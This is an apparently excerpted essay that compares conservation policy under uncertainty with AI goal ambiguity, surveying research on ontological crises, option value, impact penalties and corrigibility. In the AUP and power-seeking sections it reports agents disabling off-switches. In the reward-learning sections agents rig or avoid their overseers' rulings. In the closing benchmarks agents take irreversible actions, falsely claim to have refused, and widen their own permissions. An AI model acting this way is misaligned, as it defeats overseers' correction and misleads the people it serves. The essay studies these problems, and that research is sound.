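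Asking what the category was for might have given a better reason for that choice, but the Act has more than one purpose. In their 1996 policy, the two agencies said it supports both conserving genetic resources and maintaining natural systems and biodiversity over a representative part of their historic range. Conserving genetic resources gives little reason to save the Tennessee fish, since nearly identical ones would survive elsewhere. The argument from undiscovered uses would also be weaker, because a useful chemical in a snail darter would probably be in a stargazing darter too. The second purpose gives a stronger reason, because the species would have disappeared from a whole river system.

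Many of the dam's opponents wanted to save the valley, where farmers would lose their land and the Cherokee would lose ancestral sites. For them the fish was a way to do that, and a finding about its genes would have given them no reason to want the dam. But the agencies have said that the Act isn't a comprehensive programme for protecting biodiversity, and that a population's role in an ecosystem doesn't qualify it for protection. A court could not have treated saving the valley as the purpose of the darter's listing, even if that was why people had fought for it.

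Inquiries into purpose are therefore slow, and each side will prefer the purpose that suits it. Officials could have protected the Tennessee population while they worked out the answer. If they had dropped the protection first, the reservoir might have filled before they finished. Waiting would have cost little in this case, since the economists who studied the dam found that it wasn't worth finishing, but the same delay could be expensive for a project with large benefits.

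(By inference, an AI agent has the same three choices when its goal names a category that its new model no longer contains, and de Blanc's method of translating the goal is a version of the second.)

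## How far does the parallel with an uncertain AI hold?

De Blanc resolves an ontological crisis by translating the agent's goal before the agent acts. An agent modeled on conservation would instead leave the question open for a while and avoid actions that would rule out any of the likely answers. How well that would work depends on how similar the agent's situation is to that of conservationists.

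### Translating a goal into a new model

De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects, it may not be able to tell which states of the world meet its goal.

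Programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's own sensor readings, which mean the same thing in any model. De Blanc rejected this because programmers care about the world, not the readings, and an agent that pursues only a signal may tamper with it.

His method instead translates the goal. The programmers have given each state in the old model a score, U. The agent looks for a map, φ, that matches each state in the new model to the old states it most resembles, with a probability for each. A new state s then gets the average score of its old counterparts:

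new score of s = sum over old states o of φ(o, s) × U(o)

To find φ, the agent compares the two models' predictions and ignores the names of their states. It can translate a new state into the old model, use the old model to predict the effect of a step to the left, and translate the result back. The result should be as close as possible to the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should predict the same sensor readings. De Blanc measured each mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and looked for the maps with the smallest total divergence.

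He tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four cells. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that there are five cells. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them step by step. It got stuck at several different answers, and the best of ten runs gave this map:

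| Cell in the new model | Matching cell in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The new right end scores 1 and every other cell scores 0, as most people would expect.

This is an easy case because the agent can see the right-hand end in both models. If its goal had been to stand in the old cell 3, the same map would give the new cell 4 a score of 1 and the new cell 3 about 0.5, so the agent would go to cell 4. That is correct if the programmers wanted it one step from the right-hand end, but if they wanted it two steps from the left-hand end, it should go to cell 3. The method can't distinguish these interpretations because it compares the structure of the models and doesn't use the programmers' reasons for choosing the goal.

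De Blanc called his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and finding the map takes too much computation for large models. He hoped others would find better solutions. *Embedded Agency* (2019) still treats ontological crises as part of the unsolved problem of translating between models that don't match.

A critic argued online in 2013 that a translated goal can be too coarse. Suppose a robot wants to get as far as possible along a road that it thinks has ten positions, then learns there are a hundred. If each new position inherits the score of the old one that contained it, the last ten all get the top score, and the robot stops at the first of them. Another reader replied that de Blanc's map uses probabilities, so the scores can rise gradually. But the critic's broader point was that many new goals agree with the old one about everything the old model could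 describe, and choosing among them takes further preferences about what a sensible goal looks like, such as giving neighbouring states similar scores. Programmers have to supply those preferences too.

### Matching the parts

Writers have already linked AI with conservation, but to address other questions. In Legal Planet's *Do Androids Dream of Endangered Sheep?*, a law blogger speculated that superhumanly intelligent machines might preserve jungles and coral reefs whatever their goals were, because an ecosystem holds a vast amount of data that could prove useful some day. This is the argument from undiscovered uses, with a machine in place of the drug company, but the machine isn't unsure what its goal means. *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects the hope that AIs will preserve people much as people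 preserve nature. It calls this wishful thinking, mainly on the grounds that AIs are likely to end up with strange desires of their own.

The matches in the next table are all inferences.

| Part | Protecting a species | An AI with an ambiguous goal |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | A government | The AI system |
| Who judges later | People who may not have been born yet | Developers, users or courts |
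| Where new information comes from | Research, and the passage of time | Answers from people, and better models of the world |
| What nobody can undo | Extinction | Some physical damage, leaked secrets, lasting changes in what people want |
| Who pays for waiting | Landowners, taxpayers, people who needed the dam | Users who get less done in the meantime |

The parallel is closest for irreversible losses, since a forest is just as lost whether an official or a machine ordered it cut down. It is weaker for consulting those who will later judge the decision, which is easier for an AI. A government can't ask people in 2150 whether they want a marsh, but an AI system can often ask its developer what a word in its instructions means and get an answer the same day.

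Officials and AI systems both bear little of the harm their caution causes. But the official will hear from angry farmers and may lose an election, while the AI system faces no pressure unless its designers build it in. An AI system needs a limit like the one the safe minimum standard puts on costs, or it may keep waiting while its users bear the losses.

### Two readings of one goal

An invented example shows when waiting is worthwhile. An AI system has a goal with two readings that it considers equally likely to be right. Plan X yields 10 a period if reading 1 is right and nothing if reading 2 is. Plan Y is the reverse. Both plans are irreversible. The system can also hold, which means taking a modest action that keeps both plans possible and yields 3 a period under either reading. There are two periods, and between them people may rule on which reading is right.

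| What the system does | Reading 1 is right | Reading 2 is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits to X at once | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Commits to Y at once | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Holds, then follows a ruling | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Holds, gets no ruling, then picks X | 13 | 3 | 8 |

The system should hold if a ruling is sure to come and commit if none is coming. If a ruling comes with probability p, holding is worth 8 + 5p, which is more than 10 only when p is above 0.4. The 5 is the quasi-option value from the two-period model of land development. As with land, waiting is worthwhile only if someone is working on the question.

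The result also depends on how sure the system is of its reading. If it gives reading 1 a 60% chance, committing to X is worth 12, and it should hold only if the chance of a ruling is above 75%. If it gives reading 1 more than a 65% chance, it should commit even when a ruling is certain to come. An overconfident system will therefore stop waiting too soon, even if it calculates correctly from its own probabilities.

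*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines a similar problem for AI, the "delayed specification assistance game". A human knows the true reward function and reveals it in full at a random time. The assistant can't learn anything about it sooner and must decide how to act until then. One approach is an impact penalty, which penalizes the assistant for changing what it can still achieve. The comparison with a planner waiting for biologists' results is an inference, but the structure is much the same, because in both cases the information arrives whatever the chooser does.

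The calculation assumes that a score of 10 is worth as much under reading 1 as under reading 2. Suppose the developers had made all of reading 2's scores three times as large. Committing to Y would then be worth 30 on average and holding for a certain ruling would be worth 26, so the system would commit to Y at once, even though the ranking of the plans under each reading is unchanged. Weitzman's planner had the same difficulty putting distinctiveness and popularity on one scale. If the readings come from different moral views, there may be no correct way to convert scores between them.

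### An agent that can influence its judge

So far the ruling hasn't depended on what the system does. Suppose committing to X also causes people to adopt reading 1, perhaps because they get used to the results. X then scores 20, compared with 13 for waiting. The town that built a reservoir and raised children to love it had the same incentive. But an AI system may talk every day to the people who will judge it, so it may have far more opportunity to influence them.

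*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as her goal. Banking is the easier career, so a child who wants to be a banker scores 10 and one who wants to be a doctor scores 1. If she knows that her mother will say banking and her father will say medicine, she asks her mother. She has picked the goal that is easier to meet without learning which career is right for her. The paper calls such a learning process riggable. A learning process is uninfluenceable if the right goal depends only on facts about the world that the agent can't change, for instance if both parents would give the same answer.

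They also propose a "counterfactual" method that can make any learning process uninfluenceable. For the two readings, the method could score X by the ruling people would have given if the system had held. That ruling is still equally likely to go either way, so X is worth 10 again and the system should hold.

Requiring the agent's actions to leave the odds of each goal unchanged isn't enough. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals, so that it will want its opponent to win. The chance that it ends up wanting white to win is one half either way. But it will swap, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

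Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) had already proposed a stricter condition, that no action should change the expected odds of any goal being right, even when we assume some other fact. The chess player fails this test because, if we assume the coin lands heads, its choice determines which goal it gets. Armstrong admitted that it wasn't clear how to build an agent that meets the condition, and that the condition might be too strong to be useful.

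#### Avoiding the answer

An agent may also prefer not to ask. Armstrong imagines one that thinks it equally likely that it should bake cakes or kill people, and that can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. If it asks, it will learn the right goal and pursue it, which has an expected value of 2. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, which has an expected value of 1.5 because there is only a one in two chance that killing is the right goal.

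A badly designed agent uses its present, undecided values to score what it will do after it gets an answer. It counts a cake as worth 0.5 and three deaths as worth 1.5, so asking is worth 1 on average. That is less than the 1.5 it expects from causing the deaths without asking, so it doesn't ask. By inference, this is the same mistake as using averages in a cost-benefit analysis. In the example with two readings, such an agent would value holding at 8 even if a ruling were certain, and would commit.

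An agent without this flaw can still have a reason not to ask. If it has worked out that people will say "cake", asking is worth 1 and staying ignorant is worth 1.5.

Armstrong's other solution is to make the agent indifferent to changes in its goal. When people switch it from goal u to goal v, its score becomes

v − (what it expects to get from v after the switch) + (what it would expect from u if the switch failed)

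The agent expects the same total whether or not the switch happens, so it gains nothing by blocking or encouraging it. Until the switch, it pursues u as if u were permanent.

Indifference conflicts with the goal of keeping options open. Armstrong concedes that an indifferent agent will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now. In the example, an indifferent system that currently follows reading 1 scores X at 20 and commits immediately, even though the ruling is as likely to favor reading 2 as reading 1. Indifference therefore removes the reason to wait for the ruling along with the motive to influence it. Applying Armstrong's point to this example is an inference. Armstrong adds that such an agent might not maintain the mechanism that lets people update its values.

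#### When training rewards influence

An AI system can change what people value without anyone intending it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a system that can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. Bob now scores seeing them at −100, but once he has become a conspiracy theorist he scores each further exposure at 100. A system that maximises the sum of the scores he gives at each step will convert him whenever it has more than two steps. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks come close to maximising such a total.

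Judging everything by Bob's original preferences protects him in this case, but if he began as a conspiracy theorist, the system would aim to keep him one. The paper compares eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences change. Every definition either risked undesirable influence or was so cautious that in many settings the system could only do nothing. The paper also notes that the same numbers can fit a story where the influence seems welcome. Mathematics alone therefore can't always separate good influence from bad, which is also why Sagoff and Westeren could disagree about bringing people up to love wetlands.

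### When there is no fact to find

Scoring a plan by the ruling people would otherwise have given assumes they would have reached one. Many of the unknowns in the conservation cases were facts, such as what the yew's bark contained, but it is less clear that a goal written in old categories has a correct meaning in new ones.

Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) describes a robot that collects spare change around a house. A prankster replaces its model of everyday objects with one based on particle physics. Its goal refers to coins, the new model has none, and the robot crashes. Dai thinks people are in a similar position, since our values concern selves, other people and pain, which aren't among the basic entities of physics. He suggests there may be no principled way to translate those values, so the set of solutions "may just be null". A commenter thought the robot's problem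 was more likely to have too many solutions than none, because many possible goals would still have it collecting coins in an ordinary house.

On either view, the agent can't find the answer by research, but it can sometimes put the question off. Dai observes that people mostly keep their everyday picture of the world for deciding what matters and use physics only to improve their predictions. An AI system that manages a forest could likewise use the old species list for its goal and the genetic model for its forecasts. This would work until the system met a tree it couldn't classify with the list. Dai doubts that the human approach would keep working in a future where people could copy or merge minds.

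Even when there is no fact to discover about what a goal means, people can still decide what it should mean, and waiting for a decision differs from waiting for a fact. If reading 1 is true or false whatever anyone thinks, a system that steers people towards it has corrupted their evidence, and they may settle on the wrong reading. If the right reading is whichever one people adopt, they can't be wrong in that sense, and the 20 points for X are real. The objection to X must then be that the system made a decision that belonged to somebody else. Westeren makes a similar objection to a town that sets out to determine what its descendants will value.

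The calculation leaves out this reason for the system to hold off. Even at p = 0.3, when committing scores higher, its developers may want to settle the matter themselves and be willing to accept the losses from delay. But they should tell the system so, because a system that works only from expected scores will commit.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described roughly this role for AI in an online comment. He wrote that he would be happy if AI gave people the time, space and safety to figure out what they want, while taking actions that preserve option value. He didn't expect AI to replace people's deliberation. He thought people should decide when and how AI takes part in it, and shouldn't deploy a system just to keep up with competitors, regardless of its effect on their values. Christiano applies the idea of option value to people whose values are unsettled, and comparing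 them with the heirs to a marsh or a rare plant is an inference from his comment.

### Who uses the options

Keeping options open helps only if whoever inherits them chooses well. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises this objection to an argument about human extinction. Some people who aren't sure whether humanity's future will be good still want to prevent extinction, because it is irreversible and survivors could still choose it later. The post argues that in the worst futures, the people in charge probably won't be able or willing to make that choice, since those futures wouldn't be so bad if they were. It quotes Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who argue that most of the expected harm comes from futures run by indifferent or malicious agents, who would choose worse than we would now.

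An invented example shows how much the quality of later choices matters. Suppose there are two equally likely futures, each with a right plan and a wrong one. In the calm future, the right plan is worth 10 and the wrong one 8, and the people in charge always pick the right one, which is 1 better than the average result of a coin toss. In the bad future, the right plan is worth 10 and the wrong one −90, but the people in charge choose no better than a coin toss, so leaving the choice to them gains nothing. On average, the option to choose later is worth 0.5. An analyst who assumed that people would choose correctly in both futures would value it at 25.5, and 25 of that would come from the bad future, where the option is actually worth nothing.

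The objection is narrower than the post's title suggests. One commenter asked for a different title because the post is about preventing extinction, not about option value in general. Lukas Gloor, whom the post quotes, thinks option value still makes extinction risk "quite a bit" more important, just not overwhelmingly so. Another commenter wrote that the argument works best when the same person keeps the options and uses them, though even that person may become selfish or lose their ideals. This suggests that an AI system has the strongest reason to wait when a user wants time to think about her own affairs, and a weaker one when the choice will pass to whoever controls the system in ten years, which could be a different company or government.

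In the example with two readings, suppose a ruling is sure to come but is correct only with probability c, and the system must follow it. Holding is then worth 3 + 10c, which beats committing only when c is above 0.7. A system that thinks its judges are right 65% of the time will therefore commit at once, even though its own choice is no better than a coin toss.

That calculation is fair if the 65% is accurate, but the system estimates that figure itself, along with how likely each reading is to be right. If it underrates its judges or overrates its own reading, it will act before they can correct it. Its developers could set these numbers, or tell it to wait regardless of what it thinks of its judges, but then it would also wait for judges who really were bad.

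## How have AI researchers tried to keep options open?

Developers who don't trust a system to judge when to wait can build caution into its goal. Between 2019 and 2021, several research groups changed the reward function so that an agent lost points for closing off its own or others' future options. They worked in small simulated worlds with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions score well. Most AI agents now run on language models and take their instructions in prose, but some newer work still borrows from these methods.

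### Random goals as a stand-in

Designers often get a reward function wrong and correct it later, which is no help if the agent has already broken something. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed giving the agent extra goals besides its task and penalising any action that changes how well it could achieve them. They called this attainable utility preservation (AUP). An action a in situation s scores

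R(s, a) − λ × (sum of |Qi(s, a) − Qi(s, nothing)|) / (sum of Qi(s, nothing))

R is the reward for the task. Qi(s, a) is the most the agent could expect to score on extra goal i if it took action a and then pursued only that goal. Qi(s, nothing) is the same figure if the agent first does nothing for one step. The division keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the extra goals, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

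Suppose a robot scores 1 for crossing a garden by felling a small tree and 0.9 for walking round it. It also has two extra goals, and could score 10 on each if it did nothing. Felling the tree lowers one of these possible scores to 4, a change of 6 out of a total of 20, or 0.3. This fraction is multiplied by λ, which was 0.67 by default in the 2019 tests, and subtracted from the robot's score, so felling scores 1 − 0.67 × 0.3, or about 0.8. Walking round the tree changes neither possible score and still scores 0.9, so the robot does that, even though nobody told it to care about trees.

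Turner and colleagues picked the extra goals at random by giving every state a score between 0 and 1. They tried the method in five gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves from square to square. Each one tested whether the agent would cause a side effect that its reward didn't cover, such as wedging a crate in a corner or bumping into a person. An ordinary agent did so in three of the five worlds, and an AUP agent in none.

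That agent had a perfect model of its world. A version without one failed in only one world, where it disabled its own off-switch. This version normally used 30 random goals, but five were enough. Turner and colleagues suggest this is because most goals become easier or harder to achieve together. A crate stuck in a corner prevents the agent from achieving any goal that involves moving the crate, probably including the one the designers should have written.

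By inference, random goals serve the same purpose as phylogenetic diversity does for conservation planners, which is to stand in for something nobody can list. They have a similar weakness, because the penalty protects a thing only to the extent that losing it changes what the agent can achieve. If an agent replaced one rare fish with a common one, its best score on a random goal might change little, because it would still have thousands of other states to aim for.

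In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied the method to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. Cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earned points for creating grey cells in marked places or for removing red ones. The researchers also measured how much it disturbed patterns of green cells, which did not affect its reward.

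They used only one extra goal. To create it, they recorded what the agent saw as it moved at random for 100,000 steps, then trained a neural network to compress each view into a single number, which became the goal. The table compares the resulting agent with one trained with the same learning algorithm but no penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of the ordinary agent's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
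| Create grey cells, few green cells nearby | 28% | Higher |
| Create grey cells, more green cells nearby | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

The single random goal was not entirely arbitrary, because the network had learned what tends to vary in the game. When Turner and colleagues used a random formula instead, side effects fell by about half in the world where new cells appeared but only slightly elsewhere. A cruder penalty for any difference from the starting state prevented more damage than AUP in two of the unchanging worlds, but in the world where new cells appeared, the agent wandered about and usually scored nothing. AUP also needs a well-chosen λ, because the agent stopped moving when λ was high.

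### Averaging over future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, gave a reason for protecting other goals. On their account, side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same place. Their agent earns a bonus for how well it could do a later task that nobody has chosen yet:

bonus = β × [F(1) × V1(s) + F(2) × V2(s) + ...]

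F(i) is the chance that the later task will be task i, Vi(s) is how well the agent could do it starting from state s, and β sets how much the future counts. Each task is to reach a particular state, and it is worth less the longer the agent takes to get there. If each step reduces the value by 10%, a state two steps away is worth 0.81, a state twenty steps away is worth 0.12, and a state the agent can no longer reach is worth nothing.

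This has the same form as Kreps's value for a menu, with later tasks in place of later tastes (the comparison is an inference). Krakovna and colleagues counted every state as equally likely to be the goal, so their bonus depends on how the agent's model divides up the world. Suppose a model records ten positions for an unbroken vase and one state for a broken vase, but only whether a garden is alive or dead. Breaking the vase would rule out ten-elevenths of all states, while killing the garden would rule out only half. If the model had no entry for the fungi in the soil, the agent would lose none of its bonus by destroying them.

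An older kind of bonus rewarded an agent for being able to return to its starting state. It stops working when the task requires something irreversible. Once a cook has broken eggs for an omelette, she can't return to the starting state, so the bonus no longer discourages her from doing further irreversible damage, such as setting fire to the kitchen.

The bonus for future tasks also rewards the agent for preserving options that other people are about to use up. In one gridworld, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a person who will eat it, and the agent takes the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues corrected this with a baseline, usually what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The agent gets credit for a later task only to the extent that the task would also have been possible under the baseline. The table gives the average number of unwanted acts per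 attempt.

| Bonus | Takes the sushi | Breaks a vase | Wedges a box | Wedges boxes in a two-box puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| For future tasks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| For future tasks, with a baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

The exact calculation ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. The neural network could handle the puzzle but averaged about one side effect per attempt, compared with three for an agent without a bonus.

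The baseline also makes the agent unlike a conservationist, who would try to stop a disease that was killing the last elms in a valley. This agent would let the elms die because it didn't cause the disease.

Researchers also have to decide when the comparison starts. AUP compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that must open a door to go to the shop. Unless the agent shuts the door again, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent can't avoid the penalty for opening the door. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the agent has no further reason to shut it. This can be read as a case of Pauly's shifting baseline, with damage becoming normal one step after it starts.

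Comparing outcomes with a world in which the agent never acted avoids that mistake but can lead the agent to undo its own work. In the 2019 tests, agents using this comparison earned a point for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put it back to be destroyed, because it would have been destroyed without them.

### When two sources of evidence disagree

Alice says she wants avocado toast, but she nearly always eats cake. A household robot will be sure she wants toast if it learns only from her words, but sure she wants cake if it learns only from her behaviour. In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) asked what a robot should believe if it has learned from both.

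The usual method multiplies the probabilities that the two sources give to each possible goal. It fails if one source relies on a bad assumption, for instance if Alice mentions toast only to impress her friends. Every goal then gets a tiny probability from at least one source, and the result is probably meaningless. Krasheninnikov and colleagues wanted the robot to fall back on a wider range of possible goals until it learned more. Each of these goals can be read as one interpretation of an AI's values.

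They say explicitly that such a robot must preserve its option value while earning what reward it can, and they changed AUP in two ways to suit it. Their penalty counts only losses, averaged over the possible goals:

impact = average of max(Q(s, nothing) − Q(s, a), 0)

The robot also subtracts this impact only when it picks its next action, not from the reward it uses for planning. AUP discourages a whole plan if any part of it has a large effect, but this robot can start the plan and stop just before the step that would destroy an option, the point at which it would be worth asking Alice.

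Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested seven ways of combining two reward functions in a small simulated kitchen. The robot can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast, but can't reverse any of these steps. They ran each method five times from different random starting points. The simplest method adds the two functions together. Another, called uniform points, lists every reward function that can be made by taking each dish's score from one of the two originals, and treats them all as equally likely.

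Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD) mixes behaviour instead of scores. It simulates robots that follow each reward function, blends their behaviour in random proportions, and looks for a single reward function that would explain the blend. A variant, MIRD-IF, does the same with all the combined reward functions that the uniform points method would list.

In one test, two sources both scored pasta at 1, but one scored cake at 3 and toast at 0, while the other scored cake at 0 and toast at 3. Taking each dish's score from either source gives four possible goals.

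| Cake | Toast | Pasta | Best dish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | Cake |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | Toast |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | Cake or toast |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Pasta |

If there is only one jar of flour, making dough rules out pasta, which loses 1 point in one case out of four, or 0.25 on average. The robot gains less than that by starting early, so it leaves the flour alone. In the experiment, the four methods that allowed for the pasta case all kept the flour. MIRD covers only blends of making cake and making toast, so it made dough, which is useful for both, and then stopped. Adding the functions together gave the robot a single goal and no uncertainty, so it made cake or toast.

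Krasheninnikov and colleagues used the same test twice. They counted keeping the flour as correct if both sources may be wrong, and making dough as correct if the sources are reliable about which dishes matter. The more a robot trusts its sources, the more it gets done and the fewer options it keeps open. A town listing its descendants' possible tastes faces the same tradeoff.

Too much doubt also makes a robot too cautious. One method used a bell curve of probabilities centred on the average of the two scores. When both sources favoured cake, with scores of 1 and about 0.1, the curve still gave about a 22% chance that Alice disliked cake, so the robot wouldn't bake one.

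Another test addressed the problem of scale seen in the earlier example of two readings, where one interpretation won just because its scores were larger. One source scored toast at 1, the other scored cake at anything from 0.01 to 0.7, and the robot was supposed to make dough and stop. When the two functions were added together, the robot always made toast. With MIRD and MIRD-IF, it made toast at the expense of cake least often. These methods mix the behaviour that each function leads to, and a robot that values only cake will bake it whether the score is 0.1 or 0.7. However, the robot sometimes did nothing under these methods. Mixing behaviour also discards information, since a low score for cake may mean that Alice doesn't much care about it.

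MIRD also guarantees that following any goal in its range serves what Alice really wants at least as well as following the worse of the two sources. This guarantee helps little if both sources are badly wrong.

What a person wants may also lie between what two sources of evidence suggest. In an example that Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe but didn't test, Alice asks for the shortest flight but has usually bought the cheapest. She can choose from four flights, which cost $1 for 9 hours, $2 for 5, $6 for 2 and $9 for 1. If saving a dollar matters as much to her as saving an hour, the 5-hour flight is best, but an assistant that considers only the shortest and cheapest flights would never offer it.

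Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested the robot in a tiny kitchen, and it knew exactly how the kitchen worked. They did not test a robot that could ask Alice questions, although the point of stopping was to learn more. They also concluded that the uniform points method works well if the only aim is to preserve option value. MIRD is more useful when the robot also has to get something done.

### Whose options?

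Unlike a conservationist, who saves a marsh for other people, an agent that follows any of these methods protects its own future options, because these may include what its designers will want.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, worked out the best policy for the assistant in the delayed specification game described earlier. If it has a chance p of learning its true goal at each step, it should score each state as

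(1 − p) × average reward now + p × average best total once it knows the goal

Suppose keeping a workshop's tools brings an average reward of 2 now and allows a total of 10 later, while selling them brings 3 now and allows 6 later. The assistant should keep the tools if p is above 0.2. But the part of the formula that favours keeping them also measures the assistant's power, and Turner and colleagues warn that an assistant that maximises its power may stop people from correcting it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* proves that, in a range of situations, most reward functions have a best policy that keeps the agent's options open and avoids being switched off.

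AUP limits this by penalising gains as well as losses. In the garden example, an action that raised the robot's best score on an extra goal from 10 to 16 would incur a penalty of 0.2, the same as felling the tree. The off-switch gridworld tested this with an agent that somebody is about to switch off. A switched-off agent can't achieve anything, so disabling the switch greatly increases what it can do. The full AUP agent left the switch alone, while a version that penalised only losses disabled it.

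The agent had to look several steps ahead to notice the gain. The version without a model of its world left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, and at those values it never finished its task in the other worlds. The kitchen robot's penalty counts only losses, so by inference it has the same gap as the version that disabled the switch.

Even a penalty on gains doesn't account for anybody else's options. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) considered other people's futures instead of the agent's own. In one experiment, two agents each have to make a box in a factory with a single key. The first agent's score includes the second agent's score multiplied by a weight that the researchers choose.

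| Weight | What the first agent does | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

The first agent loses 1 by returning the key, and the second avoids losing 90, so the first has reason to return it if it gives the second's loss a weight just over one-ninetieth. An agent that considered only its own abilities would have had no reason to return it.

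Their general formula averages over a set of possible value functions, which may belong to different people or be the possible goals of one person. In the second case, the agent is keeping options open for someone else, which is close to what a conservationist does (again an inference).

Somebody still has to choose the weights. In another example, a gardener agent hates people walking through its garden. When the acting agent gave the gardener a weight of 10, it gave up 50 points to build a fence, which forced a third agent to take a longer path. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also say they don't know how to obtain a realistic set of value functions, that different people's scores may not be comparable, and that anyone could set the weights to harm people.

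More recent proposals also make people the beneficiaries. In 2025 Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham proposed that an AI system should aim to increase people's long-term power to pursue a wide variety of possible goals, in a way that discourages leaving some people with much less power than others. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) follows Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that AI systems should care for people as a mother cares for a child. It points out that AUP and the future-tasks method protect the agent's own options. Its system first rules out actions that would harm whoever is being cared for, and the agent then chooses among the rest according to its own objective.

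*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) protects a narrower option, people's ability to change the system's goal. It proves that developers can convert any goal that places no value on its own survival into one that lets people update it later. Under a stated condition, the conversion does not reduce the system's performance on the original goal.

### Written guidance

Developers can't easily attach a penalty to each action of a language-model agent. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP by replacing the random goals with scores from several overseers, such as weaker models. It penalises an action for how far its scores differ from those of a cautious default. More often, developers describe in prose how they want the model to behave and train it to follow the description.

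Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models tells Claude to be especially careful about destructive actions when working on its own, because the moment before such an action is usually when asking a person is most worth the delay. On long tasks, it suggests that Claude ask people questions, make its choices clear and reversible, and keep working while it waits. This is close to holding in the example with two readings. OpenAI's Model Spec, revised several times since 2024, asks its models to control the side effects of their actions, particularly irreversible ones, and to tell users about them.

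Both companies expect to change their texts. Anthropic predicts that parts of its constitution will look misguided, and perhaps even deeply wrong, in retrospect. It asks Claude not to undermine the company's ability to correct, retrain or shut it down, so that the company keeps the option of revision. Where the text is unclear, Claude should use the interpretation that makes the document most coherent, given Anthropic's explanations and broader intentions.

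A model that follows this advice would presumably settle on one interpretation of its values and rely on its caution about irreversible actions to limit the damage if that interpretation is wrong. This caution works only if the model recognizes that it is destroying something. If it classifies a set of old records as clutter under the present text, it may delete them without considering whether a later edition would protect them.

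Other developers attach warnings to the tools that agents use. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to software, lets suppliers label their tools as read-only or destructive. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that these labels are only advisory, and describes separate guard programs that block hard-to-reverse actions. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes classifying agents' actions by whether anyone can undo them.

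### Do agents hold back?

Tests of language-model agents in 2026 show how agents treat irreversible actions, though they give only indirect evidence about whether models follow their developers' documents. *AgentAbstain* (2026) gives the example of a travel agent whose user wants to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one. A careful agent would check that the seat is available before cancelling. The researchers tested 17 leading models with four kinds of supporting software and concluded that knowing when not to act remains unsolved. Some agents took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused.

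Agents can also learn the wrong lesson from a user's permission. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user tells an agent to delete a file from a development machine without checking first. The agent saves a note that this user prefers action to confirmation, "even for irreversible actions", though the user never said that. Later somebody asks it to remove an unreliable step that restores the access rules on a storage system. Without the note, the agent asked for confirmation and behaved unsafely in none of ten runs. The note gives it a standing instruction not to ask. Officials wrote the Gulf exemption to cover a whole industry, but this agent widened its own permission.

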